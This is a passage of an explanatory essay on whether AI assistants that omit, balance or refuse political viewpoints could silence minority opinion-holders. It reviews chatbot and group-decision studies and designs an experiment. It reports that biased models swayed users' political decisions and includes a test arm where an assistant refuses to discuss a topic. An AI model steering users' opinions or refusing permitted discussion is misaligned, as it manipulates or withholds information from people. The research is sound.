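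Evidence that silence leads to more silence is scarcer, because it requires following people over time. Matthes's *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence* surveyed the same people three times about unemployment, and the results supported the theory's account of change over time. But in the computer model of *Modelling Spirals of Silence and Echo Chambers*, a minority can silence a majority if its members mostly talk to each other. Opponents of the car ban who belong to a traders' association may be much harder to silence than the scattered people who want free buses.

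Simulated users can't establish why people keep quiet. Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents*, produced similar patterns among AI agents, but the agents have no neighbours whose disapproval they could fear, so the result is weak evidence about people's motives.

The effect would be hard to detect, as a rough calculation shows. If leaving out a view lowers its perceived support by 0.3 standard deviations, and the correlation of 0.10 is entirely causal (a generous assumption), willingness to speak falls by 0.3 × 0.10, or 0.03 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 17,400 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that. With the correlation of 0.34, the effect is about 0.10 standard deviations, and 1,500 people per group are enough. A small study that finds no silencing is therefore weak evidence that none occurs.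 One omission probably has almost no effect on one person, but the concern is that people may consult the same assistant for years.

### What happened with balanced and dissenting chatbots

A small study, *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to comparing the two expectations. In it, 83 students discussed whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. They first talked to a chatbot built on GPT-3.5 that either gave arguments on both sides, always disagreed with them or always agreed with them. Each student then discussed the same question with a person who was in fact a research assistant, following a script to disagree with the student and gradually work towards agreement.

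| Chatbot | Students | Changed position after the chatbot | Agreed with the person | Disagreed with the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 29 | 31% | 39% | 11% |
| Opposing | 27 | 59% | 31% | 14% |
| Reinforcing | 27 | 33% | 49% | 12% |

(The last two columns show the share of exchanges in the later discussion. The rest were unclear or mixed.)

The balanced chatbot changed fewer students' minds than the opposing one, and students trusted it more. This fits the idea that neutrality protects people from pressure, although the 28-point difference has a margin of error of about 25 points. The balanced chatbot also didn't make students noticeably less willing to disagree with a person.

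But there was no group without a chatbot, so nobody knows how many of the 31% would have changed position anyway. Moving to "not sure" also counted as a change. More importantly, neither side was a clear minority, since 42 students began in favour and 37 against.

*Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Soohwan Lee and Kyungho Lee, 2026) reports an experiment that looked directly at outnumbered people. In it, 96 Koreans made business decisions in 24 groups, each with three seniors in the majority and one junior in the minority. Some groups had no AI. In others, an AI posted arguments against the emerging consensus. In a third set, the AI also took private messages from the junior and relayed them in its own words, so that nobody could tell which points were the junior's.

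In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), the AI's own counterarguments made juniors feel less marginalised and more satisfied. Relaying juniors' views increased participation but lowered their satisfaction and their psychological safety, the sense that they could speak without being punished. Their average safety score was 4.25 without AI, 4.08 with counterarguments and 3.17 with relayed messages. Seniors often dismissed what came from the AI, and one said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Groups followed the seniors' preference in 80% of decisions across all three conditions.

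The experiment had only 24 juniors, so the exact scores deserve little weight, and a junior employee's position differs from that of a citizen with a rare opinion. Still, the experiment suggests that mentioning a view does not necessarily protect the people who hold it. If the hypothetical assistant tells the council that some residents oppose the ban, those residents may feel less alone, but the council may find the objection easier to ignore than if a neighbour had raised it.

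### The missing experiment

None of these studies randomly assigns people to a balanced, refusing or one-sided assistant and reports the results separately for people with minority views. Two other studies do part of this. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) gave Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral model, and found that the biased models swayed people regardless of their politics. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared four kinds of advocacy with a neutral model and with no conversation. Neither study included an assistant that refuses, and Democrats and Republicans are too numerous to serve as a proxy for a small minority.

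For the hypothetical car ban, the full experiment would have six arms.

| Arm | What the assistant does | What it helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Discusses an unrelated subject for the same length of time | What happens without any discussion of the ban |
| Refusal | Declines to discuss the ban | Whether silence makes a view seem unwelcome |
| One-sided | Argues for a full ban | Pressure towards the most common view |
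| Two-sided | Argues for and against, without mentioning exemptions | The effect of an omitted view |
| Complete | Sets out all three positions | Whether being included protects people |
| Complete, with shares | Adds that 50%, 30% and 20% hold them | Whether knowing the numbers silences people |

The last arm matters because telling users how many people hold each view has an obvious benefit but could also do harm. If Noelle-Neumann was right, opponents of the ban could become discouraged when they read that only 20% agree with them. The same figure could also encourage opponents who had thought they were nearly alone.

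Participants would rate each option from 0 to 100, as in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), before and after the first conversation. They would also estimate how many residents share their view and say how much they trust the assistant. To measure expression, the researchers should invite everyone to post a signed comment where neighbours can read and answer it, because people can say they would speak up without having to do it. To measure convergence, they would compare the gaps between groups and count how many people still hold each view.

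Because people return to their assistants, the conversations should continue weekly for a month, with another survey a month after the final conversation. Long follow-ups are practical, since *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) questioned participants again at least a month after they had talked to a chatbot.

The sample has to be large enough for each group of opinion-holders, not just for the public as a whole. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two arms,

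people needed per arm = 15.7 / d²

Detecting an effect of 0.2, about the size of the convergence that Conlon and Schwardmann found, requires roughly 390 people per arm. If a quarter drop out before the last survey, that becomes about 520. Six arms and three groups, one for each position, bring the total to about 9,400. Opponents make up only 20% of the public, so the researchers would have to screen about 15,700 people to find enough. Detecting a difference of 0.2 between an arm's effects on opponents and supporters would take twice as many participants. Comparing just two arms among the 4% who want free public transport would mean screening about 26,000 people.

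Even this experiment would probably miss a drop of 0.03 in willingness to speak. Its main outcome should therefore be people's estimates of how many residents share their view, because an omission would have to change those estimates before it could start a spiral. The most informative comparison is between people who want exemptions in the two-sided arm and those in the complete arm. If the estimates are lower in the two-sided arm, giving "both sides" is making their view look rarer than it is.
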